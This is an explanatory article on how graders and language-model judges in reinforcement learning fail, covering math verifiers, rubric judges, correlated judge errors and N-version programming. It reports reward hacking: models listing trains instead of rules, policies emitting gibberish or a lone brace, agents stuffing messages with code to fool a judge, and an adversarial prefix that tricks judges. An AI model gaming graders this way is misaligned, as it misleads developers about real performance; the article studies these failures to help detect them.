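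A useful set of new tests can still reject correct programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports a problem on which generated tests reduced the acceptance of wrong solutions from 20.28% to 3.00%, but also reduced the acceptance of correct ones from 100% to 80.52%. The researchers kept the tests because the problem was hard and the original suite did not cover many of its subtleties. They set limits in advance on how many correct solutions a new suite could reject, and discarded some suites that tested inputs outside the specification.

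Running new tests on a known correct solution is an easy first check, but it can't detect a test that accepts only that solution. The developer's own fix passes the `get_annotation` test, just as KernelBench's reference program passed after the fixers had blocked `load_inline`. Finding such faults requires running the tests on several correct solutions written in different ways, or having a person compare the rejected program with the task description.

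## Mathematics and logic graders that disagree about the same answer

Two careful programmers can write code to compare a final answer with an answer key and get opposite verdicts on the same correct answer, even though this seems simpler than testing code.

One problem in MATH-500 gives each of seven islands a one-in-five chance of holding treasure and asks for the probability that exactly four of them do. The answer key has 448/15625. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a response that ended with 0.028672 in a box, meaning inside the command `\boxed{}`, which mathematics models commonly use to mark a final answer. The two numbers are exactly equal. A grader that relies on hand-written rules processes such a response in three steps, and any of them can go wrong:

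1. Extraction. The grader searches the response for the final answer. If it looks for a box, it finds 0.028672. If it looks for a fixed sentence such as "Final answer is", it finds nothing and marks the response wrong.
2. Parsing. The grader turns the extracted text into a mathematical object. A plain decimal causes little trouble, but Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists intervals, matrices and even "100%" among the answers that an older grader could not read. The answer key can suffer too. The developers behind the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that parsing a reference answer directly could alter it, so they put it in a box first.
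3. Comparison. A grader that compares text rejects 0.028672 because the key has a fraction. A grader that computes both values accepts it.

Rejecting 0.028672 is clearly a false negative. It is harder to say whether 0.333333 should count as 1/3. Math-Verify, an open-source grader from Hugging Face, accepts it, but the grader it replaced did not. Either verdict could be right, depending on whether the problem requires an exact value, so someone has to settle this in the task specification before calling either grader faulty.

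### Verdicts on equivalent answers

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured grading errors in four graders without human labels. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their value, for example by adding a full stop, so any rejection was an error. Xin also changed whole-number answers by one, which a correct grader should always reject.

| Grader | Equivalent rewrites accepted | No verdict | Answers off by one |
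|---|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 0% | Rejected all |
| Cascade: text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | 12.7% | Accepted all from 10,000 up |
| Math-Verify, default settings | 79.9% | 0% | Rejected all |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 0% | Rejected all |

Xin scored each grader only on the kinds of rewrites Xin thought its developers meant it to handle, so the acceptance rates come from overlapping sets of rewrites. With the default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of Math-Verify's failures. For example, it rejected 1/2 when a full stop followed it.

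The cascade never rejected a correct answer it could parse, but it allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it accepted 10,001 in place of 10,000. It rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers below 10,000 and accepted all 206 at or above it, so problems with small answers would not have revealed the fault.

Shared code was a poor predictor of agreement. On the equivalent rewrites, all of which were correct answers, the two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed 49.9% of the time, while the text normaliser and the cascade disagreed on only 0.4% of those that both could judge. But the normaliser and the cascade disagreed on every off-by-one answer of 10,000 or more. Agreement on correct answers is therefore not evidence enough that two graders will agree on the wrong answers a policy might learn to produce.

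Xin trained no models, and real responses do not contain these rewrites in equal proportions. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based graders, including Math-Verify and the grader supplied with verl, on real responses. More than 99% of the answers that these graders accepted were correct, but they missed 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on the hardest dataset. GPT-4o labelled which answers were correct, and its labels agreed closely with people's on a sample of 1,000. The graders missed more correct answers when the responses came from stronger models.

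These false negatives also affected training. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.0 on six mathematics benchmarks when Math-Verify alone supplied the reward, and 57.3 when a small language model rechecked the answers that Math-Verify rejected.

When a developer compares two rule-based graders before training, most disagreements will therefore probably be correct answers that the stricter grader rejects. That can change once a policy has learned to exploit one of the graders.

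Developers already use this kind of differential testing. Before its experiments, the Skywork team compared several graders' verdicts with human judgements. It found more errors of both kinds in the original MATH grader and the DeepScaleR project's grader, and chose a text comparison followed by Math-Verify. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a test set of 168 answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed. Collecting disagreements is an efficient way to find hard cases, but the set omits any answer that both graders misjudged, and Math-Verify will do worse on it than on ordinary answers.

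### A faulty grader paired with a strict one

The faulty arithmetic grader that credited the first number in a response was part of a larger experiment by Ray. The experiment covered arithmetic, short Python functions, and tool calls, which are structured requests for another program to do something, such as send an email. For each task, Ray wrote one grader with planted bugs and a stricter one, generated wrong responses of known types, and recorded both graders' verdicts.

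Over ten runs, the faulty graders accepted 83.2% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 86.9% of the wrong tool calls and 55.7% of the wrong programs, while the strict graders accepted none. Ray then added the missing checks one at a time to see which mattered most. In arithmetic, requiring a marked final answer reduced the false-positive rate from 83.3% to 23.3%, checking for contradictory answers changed nothing, and tightening the numerical tolerance removed the remaining false positives. For tool calls, the largest improvement came from checking the values in the request, which reduced the rate from 74.8% to 37.4%. For code, it came from checking what the function returned instead of what it printed.

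Ray tried a second optimiser, a basic learning algorithm that adjusts each response template's probability according to reward. Like the template search, it ended with high reward and low correctness.

| Optimiser and task | Average reward from the faulty grader | Share correct according to the strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| Template search, arithmetic | 0.967 | 0.154 |
| Template search, tool calls | 1.000 | 0.150 |
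| Learning algorithm, arithmetic | 0.972 | 0.169 |
| Learning algorithm, tool calls | 1.000 | 0.178 |

When the strict grader supplied the reward, the gap between reward and correctness fell to exactly zero. The same grader also measured correctness, so the gap would have been zero whatever bugs it had, and the result is not evidence that the grader works.

The strict graders' perfect record on wrong responses should also be interpreted cautiously. Ray wrote the toy tasks, the planted bugs, the wrong responses and the strict graders, so the record shows only that the graders handle mistakes he thought of. He describes them as a stand-in for the truth only on these cases.

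Ray's test with existing software is more informative. He gave 100 of the arithmetic responses, 60 wrong and 40 correct, to Math-Verify and to a grader built on SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Both accepted all 40 correct responses, but Math-Verify also accepted 10 of the wrong ones, while the SymPy grader accepted none. All 10 contained the right value but did not mark it as the final answer. Ray calls this a mismatch with his stricter rules, and another developer might reasonably give such responses credit.

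The SymPy grader could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, against 90 for Math-Verify. Since it accepted every correct answer, the 24 it could not parse were all wrong, and it rejected them without evaluating the mathematics. On a set with more varied correct answers, the same parsing limits could produce false negatives. An extreme case in the replay was jsonschema, a program that checks structured data, which accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls only because it could not parse any of them. Like Xin, Ray recommends reporting how many responses a grader could parse alongside its error rates. In differential testing, a developer who records a parsing failure as a rejection may mistake it for a judgement about the answer.

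### Scores that changed with the grader

Hugging Face ran a public leaderboard of open models, now archived, that included 1,324 of the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark. The prompt gave five worked examples that each ended with a sentence in a fixed format, and the grader looked for the model's answer in that sentence. In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced the grader with Math-Verify and re-evaluated all 3,751 models submitted since the previous June. On average, each model was credited with 61 more correct answers, which raised its score by 4.66 percentage points.

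The change raised some models' scores much more than others', so the top 20 in mathematics changed substantially. The scores of Qwen models more than doubled, and those of DeepSeek models almost tripled because they usually put their answers in a box that the old grader could not read. Hugging Face had first become suspicious because Qwen models scored far below their developers' reported results, so an outside measurement led to the discovery here too.

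Hugging Face does not report checking how many wrong answers the new grader accepts, so false positives could account for some of the increase. The high precision that Huang and colleagues measured suggests that false positives account for little of it.

The same problem can distort the measured benefit of training. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores that seven reinforcement learning papers reported for their untrained models with official or standardised figures. Most of the papers understated the untrained model's score, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the official or standardised figure for the untrained one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu list answer parsing as one possible cause, along with prompts, sampling settings and limits on response length. Because the published figures came from different set-ups, the comparison does not show how much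 of the difference came from the grader.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, isolated the grader's contribution by scoring the same stored responses several times. Lyu took released models trained by RLVR, mainly on mathematics, and compared them with their untrained versions on multiple-choice questions outside that field. The extraction code came from public repositories, supplemented by an extractor that Lyu wrote to read a stated answer either in a box or in the text. For Qwen2.5-7B and a trained version of it, the results on 500 science questions were:

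| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | 30.6 points |
| Lyu's extractor | A box or a stated answer in the text | 9.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math | A box, then letters in the text | 1.0 point |
| simple-evals | A line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

The untrained model often ended with a sentence such as "The correct answer is B", while the trained one put B in a box. An extractor that reads only boxed answers therefore missed many of the untrained model's correct answers. If training reduces the number of correct answers a grader misses, the grader can exaggerate the gain without ever accepting a wrong answer.

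Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's. By that measure, 82% of the gain came from a change of format. Because this figure depended on Lyu's own extractor, Lyu also had language models read a sample of the responses without seeing the answer key or any extractor's verdict. Their readings put the share at 77%. The language models shared no code with the extractor, and the two methods agreed on 98.6% of the responses in which the extractor found an answer. They differed mainly where it found none, and there the language models credited the trained models with more correct answers.

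The 82% does not estimate how far published gains are wrong, because Lyu chose the prompts and applied box-reading extractors to benchmarks that the extractors' developers had not used them for. The developers of the four trained models used a script based on Qwen's code, which also reads letters in the text. In a 32-billion-parameter pair that used a different training method, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain, with a wide margin of error. The untrained model in that pair already boxed nearly every answer when asked.

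Rescoring stored responses requires no further training and can run on a laptop. It works because the extractors search different parts of a response for the answer. If every grader accepts the same undesirable answer because the specification allows it, another extractor will not help.

### A list of trains instead of a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found a case of this kind in SLR-Bench, a logic benchmark. Each task describes trains and their cars, labels each train eastbound or westbound, and asks for the shortest logical rule that explains the labels. For example, if train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

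The checker applied the model's rule to the trains in the task and compared the resulting labels with the correct ones, so it also accepted `eastbound(train0).`, which only repeats a label from the question. On one problem, GPT-5-mini listed ten eastbound trains by name. On another, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a general rule but named particular cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged the model to conceal the trick, but we can't tell from the output alone.

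To detect these shortcuts, the researchers renamed every train and car, left their colours and other properties unchanged, and tested the model's original answer on the renamed task. An answer that passes the original check but fails the renamed one is a shortcut. For example, a list that mentions train0 fails when no train has that name, while a rule about red cars works equally well under any names.

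Rewriting the original checker in new code would not have exposed the problem. A second programmer working from the same specification would also check whether the answer labels every train correctly, and the list does. Bug-free code would accept it, so s, the share of these false positives that the second grader repeats, would be 1 even if the two programs shared no code. The renamed test can use the original checker's code because its protection comes from also requiring the answer to be correct after the names are changed.

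The benchmark's hardest tier has 250 tasks. The last column below is the sum of the first two, which is roughly what the original checker would have reported.

| Model, hardest tier | Passed with new names | Shortcuts | Accepted by the original check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
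| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

With the original check alone, GPT-5-nano would have appeared the best of these models, although it found a real rule on only 3% of the tasks.

Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts are specific to models trained by RLVR, since none of the other models they compared used them. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three RLVR-trained models they tested from the open Olmo family took no shortcuts. The third, Olmo-3.1 32B, had undergone more reinforcement learning than its predecessor and took 13 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks.

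Better evidence comes from an experiment that trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, changing only the grader. With the original check as the reward, scores on the original and renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. After that, the original score kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renamed test as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment included only one run with each grader, on one benchmark, but nobody had planted the flaw or shown the model how to use it.

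The renamed test detects only answers that depend on names. A model could describe each eastbound train by its own combination of colours and lengths, and that answer would pass both checks even though it only lists the trains. Catching it would take a different test, such as a limit on the rule's length or a set of new trains with known labels.

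## Language-model judges checked by a panel of other judges

Rule-based graders need a short final answer to compare with an answer key. An open-ended question, such as how to treat a sprained ankle, has many good answers, so developers often have a language model grade the response. This model, called a judge, receives the question, the response and written instructions, and returns a verdict.

Running judges on separate code does little to make them independent, because a judge's behaviour comes mostly from its training. Two judges from different companies may have learned from much the same text, and one may even have learned from the outputs of models related to the other. Perplexity's Decider, which grades by choosing among fixed answers, is a fine-tuned Qwen model. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that the Decider's training code labels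 some examples with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An OpenAI judge is therefore a weaker check on the Decider than one would expect from a different company's model.

Judges can also share the instructions that developers give them, including any mistaken rule in the grading prompt.

### Training on a rubric

A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer to one question and gives each a weight. The judge decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward is the combined weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets the first and third earns 0.7.

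Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used rubric-based rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. In each field they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models, each from a different company (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), regraded the responses, but its grades were never used as rewards.

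Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions. The researchers identified the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They counted a new credit as exploitation if all three panel judges rejected it. The exploitation rate is the share of new credits, by weight, that counted as exploitation.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
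| Agreement with the panel's majority before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

The weak judge's reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. When the researchers repeated the experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate on medical questions also rose by about 25 points, so the problem was not limited to a small policy. They ran each configuration only once.

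The strong judge agreed with the panel on 92% of all verdicts, including those on many easy criteria, but the panel rejected between 15% and 28% of its new credits, which are verdicts that had just changed in the policy's favour. This rejection rate did not trend upwards, and a steady rate is weak evidence of exploitation. The policy writes a new response at each checkpoint, so a borderline criterion can fail at one checkpoint and pass at the next, and a judge that makes ordinary mistakes will wrongly credit some of these changes. The rising rate under the weak judge is harder to explain this way.

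Results were similar on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge improved until about step 350 and then held steady. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, graded the responses, so HealthBench provided new questions and rubrics but not a very different kind of judge.

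The two training judges also made similar kinds of mistakes. In 36.0% of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, the judge accepted a response that met only part of the criterion. In 34.6%, it credited something the response left unstated, and in 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a broad match of topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. Both judges are OpenAI models, and GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, wrote the descriptions used to classify the errors.

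Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to produce the same responses without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks unprompted. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of training. The method takes less compute than running three large models, but it still measures the policy against the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric omits.

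### What the panel can miss

The training judge and the three panel judges in a run all received the same rubric and grading prompt. Under one rule in that prompt, a response can meet a criterion containing "such as", "for example" or "including" without mentioning every example listed. If the rubric's writer meant to require the whole list, all four judges could accept an incomplete answer, and the exploitation rate would not count it.

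The panel can also wrongly reject a credit. Mahmoud and colleagues used macro-F1 to compare the judges with medical and science experts. This measure of agreement weights passes and failures equally and has a maximum of 100.

| Judge | Medical experts | Science experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, the weak training judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| The panel, when a failure requires all three to reject | 80.5 | 80.3 |

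By this measure, the panel matches expert opinion hardly better than the strong judge it was meant to check. When the two disagree, either could be right. The researchers call their exploitation rates conservative because a credit counts as exploitation only if all three panel judges reject it. That is reasonable if unanimous rejections are nearly always correct, but not if all three judges tend to be too strict on the same criteria. The comparison with experts can't show which is true, because it used different rubrics and its responses came from older GPT-4 models.

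The rubric mattered more than the choice of judge. The panel compared the final responses of the medical policy trained with the strong judge with those of the untrained model. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when using the rubric, but the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4% without it. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

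Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged this, because 90.2% of their weight was on criteria that reward a response for containing something. A policy can meet many of these criteria by writing more, and responses in this run became 2.8 times as long. However, the instructions for judging without a rubric may have exaggerated the reversal. Under them, the judges had to score conciseness separately and rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The same three models gave both verdicts, so changing the instructions was enough to reverse the panel's preference.

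### Accurate judges that are easy to fool

Choosing a held-out judge by its accuracy on a set of labelled answers is risky, as Huang and colleagues show. They took the small DeepSeek model that had improved training by rechecking Math-Verify's rejections, and fine-tuned it to grade better. On answers Math-Verify had rejected, the model's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of correct answers it accepts) rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

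Training collapsed with the better grader but not with the original version of the model. After about 450 steps with the better grader, the reward jumped, but GPT-4o's grades for a sample of 1,000 responses at each saved checkpoint showed no matching improvement. Accuracy on the benchmarks then fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish.

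The system consulted the model only after Math-Verify rejected an answer, so Math-Verify had rejected every one of these exploits. Either grader's approval was enough to earn the reward, so the model added its own false positives to Math-Verify's. Logging the two verdicts separately would have recorded the exploits as disagreements, which a reader could have found.

The researchers also tested graders on 13 kinds of attack, using about 471 problems. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded for two of these kinds. An adversarial prefix is a phrase such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct."

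| Grader | Precision | Recall | Adversarial prefix | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DeepSeek model, 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.62 | 35.0% | 10.6% |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 22.1% | 18.1% |
| xVerify, 3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

General-verifier and xVerify had the same precision, but only general-verifier was easy to fool. Both were trained for the task, so specialised training does not always make a grader vulnerable. xVerify gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, and Huang and colleagues suspect that written reasoning gives an attacker something to disrupt.

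A fixed list of attacks is also an imperfect guide. Fine-tuning halved the success rate of the researchers' gibberish attacks, yet gibberish was one of the two tricks the policy found.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to s, the share of the training grader's exploited false positives that a held-out grader repeats. Few labelled test sets contain an opening brace as an answer, so a judge that grades 95% of ordinary answers correctly could still accept every such response, making s equal to 1. Math-Verify fails to recognise many correct answers, but it would be more useful than that judge for detecting this exploit. A developer choosing a held-out judge should therefore test it on outputs that the training grader has wrongly accepted, as well as on ordinary ones.

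### A message full of code

Surrounding a judge with strict checks means it makes fewer decisions, but a policy can still attack those that remain. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, tests agents on tasks in a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps. Its verifier compares each action that changes something on the phone with a reference solution written by people. Ordinary code checks exact details, such as which email the agent replied to. A judge, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, compares free text, such as the content of a message.

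When the researchers used this verifier as the reward, the policy learned to exploit it in the search tasks. These require only one such action, a message to the user with the answer, so the reward depends almost entirely on the judge. The policy filled its messages with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and produced false positives. In one example, the user had asked which contact appeared in the most calendar events. The judge accepted a message that opened as if to answer, continued with a long series of nested conditions and never named anyone.

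Froger and colleagues added a check on the message's style that works the same way for every task. In follow-up experiments, this stopped the exploit and prevented further hacking. They don't say how much the exploit had inflated the reward. The new check also relies on a language model, so they fixed the problem by checking a different property of the message, without adding an independent judge.

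The verifier also agreed with 98% of the labels that people had given to 450 agent runs. A judge without the exact checks agreed with 72%. Replacing Llama with either Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave 96% agreement. But these runs came from agents built on various models attempting the benchmark, so they probably contain few messages that training had shaped to confuse a judge. We can't tell from these results whether Gemini or Claude would have rejected the coded message.

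### How often judges make the same mistakes

Language models often agree on wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Grading the other models against one model's answers inflated the scores of less accurate models, because shared mistakes were marked as correct. The inflation was often greatest for models from the same company as the grading model, which is a reason not to use a judge from the policy's own family.

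Two studies measured the errors that language-model judges share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of 100 human annotators. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to choose the better of two responses. Both studies use the average correlation between judges' errors to calculate how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel.

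| Panel | Study | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Three Gemini models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Five small open models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| The six large models and five small ones above | Hossain and colleagues | 0.19 | 3.8 |

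Using judges from several model families helped very little. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.39 between models from different families and about 0.44 between models from the same family. The three most correlated pairs were all between models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

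Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, since Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree. But the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges even on items where at least 80% of annotators chose the same label. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar.

Mixing strong and weak judges increased independence more. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between a large commercial model and a small open one. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

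Rao and Callison-Burch studied rubric grading, the closest match to the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues. They gave the same criteria to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and to judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. On the 84 wrong verdicts in which Jev was most confident, the other judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected from their usual behaviour. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Combining the judges' verdicts never did significantly better than using the best single judge.

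The rubrics may explain part of this agreement. Human raters followed each benchmark's own instructions, while the models received criteria that Rao and Callison-Burch had rewritten. If the rewriting left out a rating convention, every model would lack it. Among responses rated by several people, the raters also disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors, so the "correct" verdict was often debatable.

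None of these studies of shared errors trained a policy against the judges, so they don't measure s directly. They do suggest that a panel like the one in the rubric experiment is most useful when the training judge is much weaker than the panel's judges, because large models seem to share few errors with much weaker ones. By the end of training in that experiment, the panel unanimously rejected most of the new credits that GPT-4o-mini gave. If the training judge were one of the most capable models, a panel of its competitors would probably repeat more of its mistakes, so a low exploitation rate would be less reassuring.

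## Whether separately written programs fail separately

People who write programs separately often make the same mistakes, as language-model judges do. Software engineers studied this long before anyone needed graders for reinforcement learning, because they hoped to make aircraft and reactor software safer with N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The finished system runs all the versions on every input and uses the majority's answer.

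Taking a majority vote among separately written programs works best if they fail independently. If each of three versions fails on 1% of inputs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about 0.03% of inputs. If all three fail on the same 1%, voting is no more reliable than using one version. A developer who writes a second grader to catch the first one's errors similarly relies on the two failing on different inputs.

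### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. In the experiment, 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote their own version of the same program in Pascal. The program reads simulated radar reflections, evaluates 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and determines whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could consult any reference books but could not discuss the project with one another.

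Knight and Leveson required each program to pass 200 random tests before it entered their experiment. They used a different set of tests for each program, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a reference program that had already run on several million test cases.

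The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to a recalculation in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The excess is about a hundred standard deviations. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

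About half of the 45 faults in the programs involved more than one version, and programs from different universities shared faults. For instance, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are on a line. More than one student forgot one of these two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these faults, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

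Using several versions still reduced failures. On every input, at least 19 of the 27 versions were right, so a majority vote among all 27 would never have been wrong. Groups of three had an average failure rate of 0.00004, compared with 0.0007 for single versions. Knight and Leveson concluded only that reliability estimates that assume independence could be far too optimistic.

### The critics and the reply

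Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the student programmers had followed no common development standard, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the program was too small to allow much diversity. In their own experiment at UCLA, six teams had produced 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

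In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their programs before submitting them, and that the 200 tests were only an entry check. The programs also failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, although at least one of those experiments may have used harder inputs. UCLA's longer specification, at 64 pages, prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left its programmers less room to differ.

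Counting identical faults doesn't test whether programs fail independently, because two programs can fail on the same input for different reasons. Some of the coincident failures in the 1986 experiment came from faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs. Similarly, Lean's proof kernel and an old copy of nanoda both accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, each because of a different bug.

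The best support for Knight and Leveson came from a NASA study of 20 programs written at four universities. It also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Its development method was close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. Using students was still a weakness of all these experiments, including UCLA's. A participant with more than ten years of professional experience shared failures with a student who had none, but one pair isn't enough to show how professionals would have done.

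Mark Joseph, another of the critics, objected to the definition of failure. If two of three versions fail but give different wrong answers, neither wrong answer has a majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has also failed. The objection doesn't apply to graders that only accept or reject. Each output has only one possible wrong verdict, so two graders that are both wrong about it always agree.

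### Why separate work leads to shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how failures can coincide even if the programmers have no contact at all. They treated each version as a random draw from all the programs that people might write for a specification. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly drawn version fails on input x. The probability that two versions fail together follows in three steps:

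1. Fix one input x. Two separately drawn versions both fail on it with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)².
2. Average over all inputs, weighting each by how often it occurs. One version fails with probability E[θ], and two fail together with probability E[θ²].
3. The variance of θ is E[θ²] − E[θ]², so:

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be E[θ]², where θ is the probability that a version fails on a given input. The actual probability also includes the variance of θ, which is positive unless every input that occurs is equally difficult. When difficulty varies, a failure by the first version is evidence that the input is hard, which makes a failure by the second more likely.

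Suppose θ is 0.5 on 2% of inputs and 0 on the rest. One version then fails on 1% of inputs, and two fail together on 0.25 × 2%, or 0.5%, fifty times the 0.01% that independence predicts. In each row below, a single version fails on 1% of inputs, and only the spread of difficulty changes. The last column uses Eckhardt and Lee's voting formula, in which a majority of three versions fails on input x with probability 3θ² − 2θ³.

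| Difficulty | Two versions both fail | Second fails, given that the first does | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.01 on every input | 0.01% | 1% | 0.03% |
| θ = 0.1 on 10% of inputs | 0.1% | 10% | 0.28% |
| θ = 0.5 on 2% of inputs | 0.5% | 50% | 1% |
| θ = 0.8 on 1.25% of inputs | 0.8% | 80% | 1.12% |
| θ = 1 on 1% of inputs | 1% | 100% | 1% |

When θ is 0.5, voting is no better than using one version. When it is 0.8, voting is worse, because most versions are wrong on the hard inputs and outvote the ones that are right.

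Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA and θB, and the result becomes:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose a version written with method A fails with probability 0.5 on 2% of inputs, and a version written with method B fails with the same probability on a different 2%. Each version fails on 1% of inputs on average, but the two never fail on the same input. The covariance is −0.0001, which cancels the product of the two averages, 0.0001.

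Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, caution that a difference in method doesn't by itself justify expecting such a good result. For that, the inputs that are hard for one method have to be easy for the other. Text comparison and numerical comparison can complement each other in this way. In Xin's tests, a numerical comparison accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000, and a plain text comparison would have rejected it. However, any error in the answer key would affect both methods.

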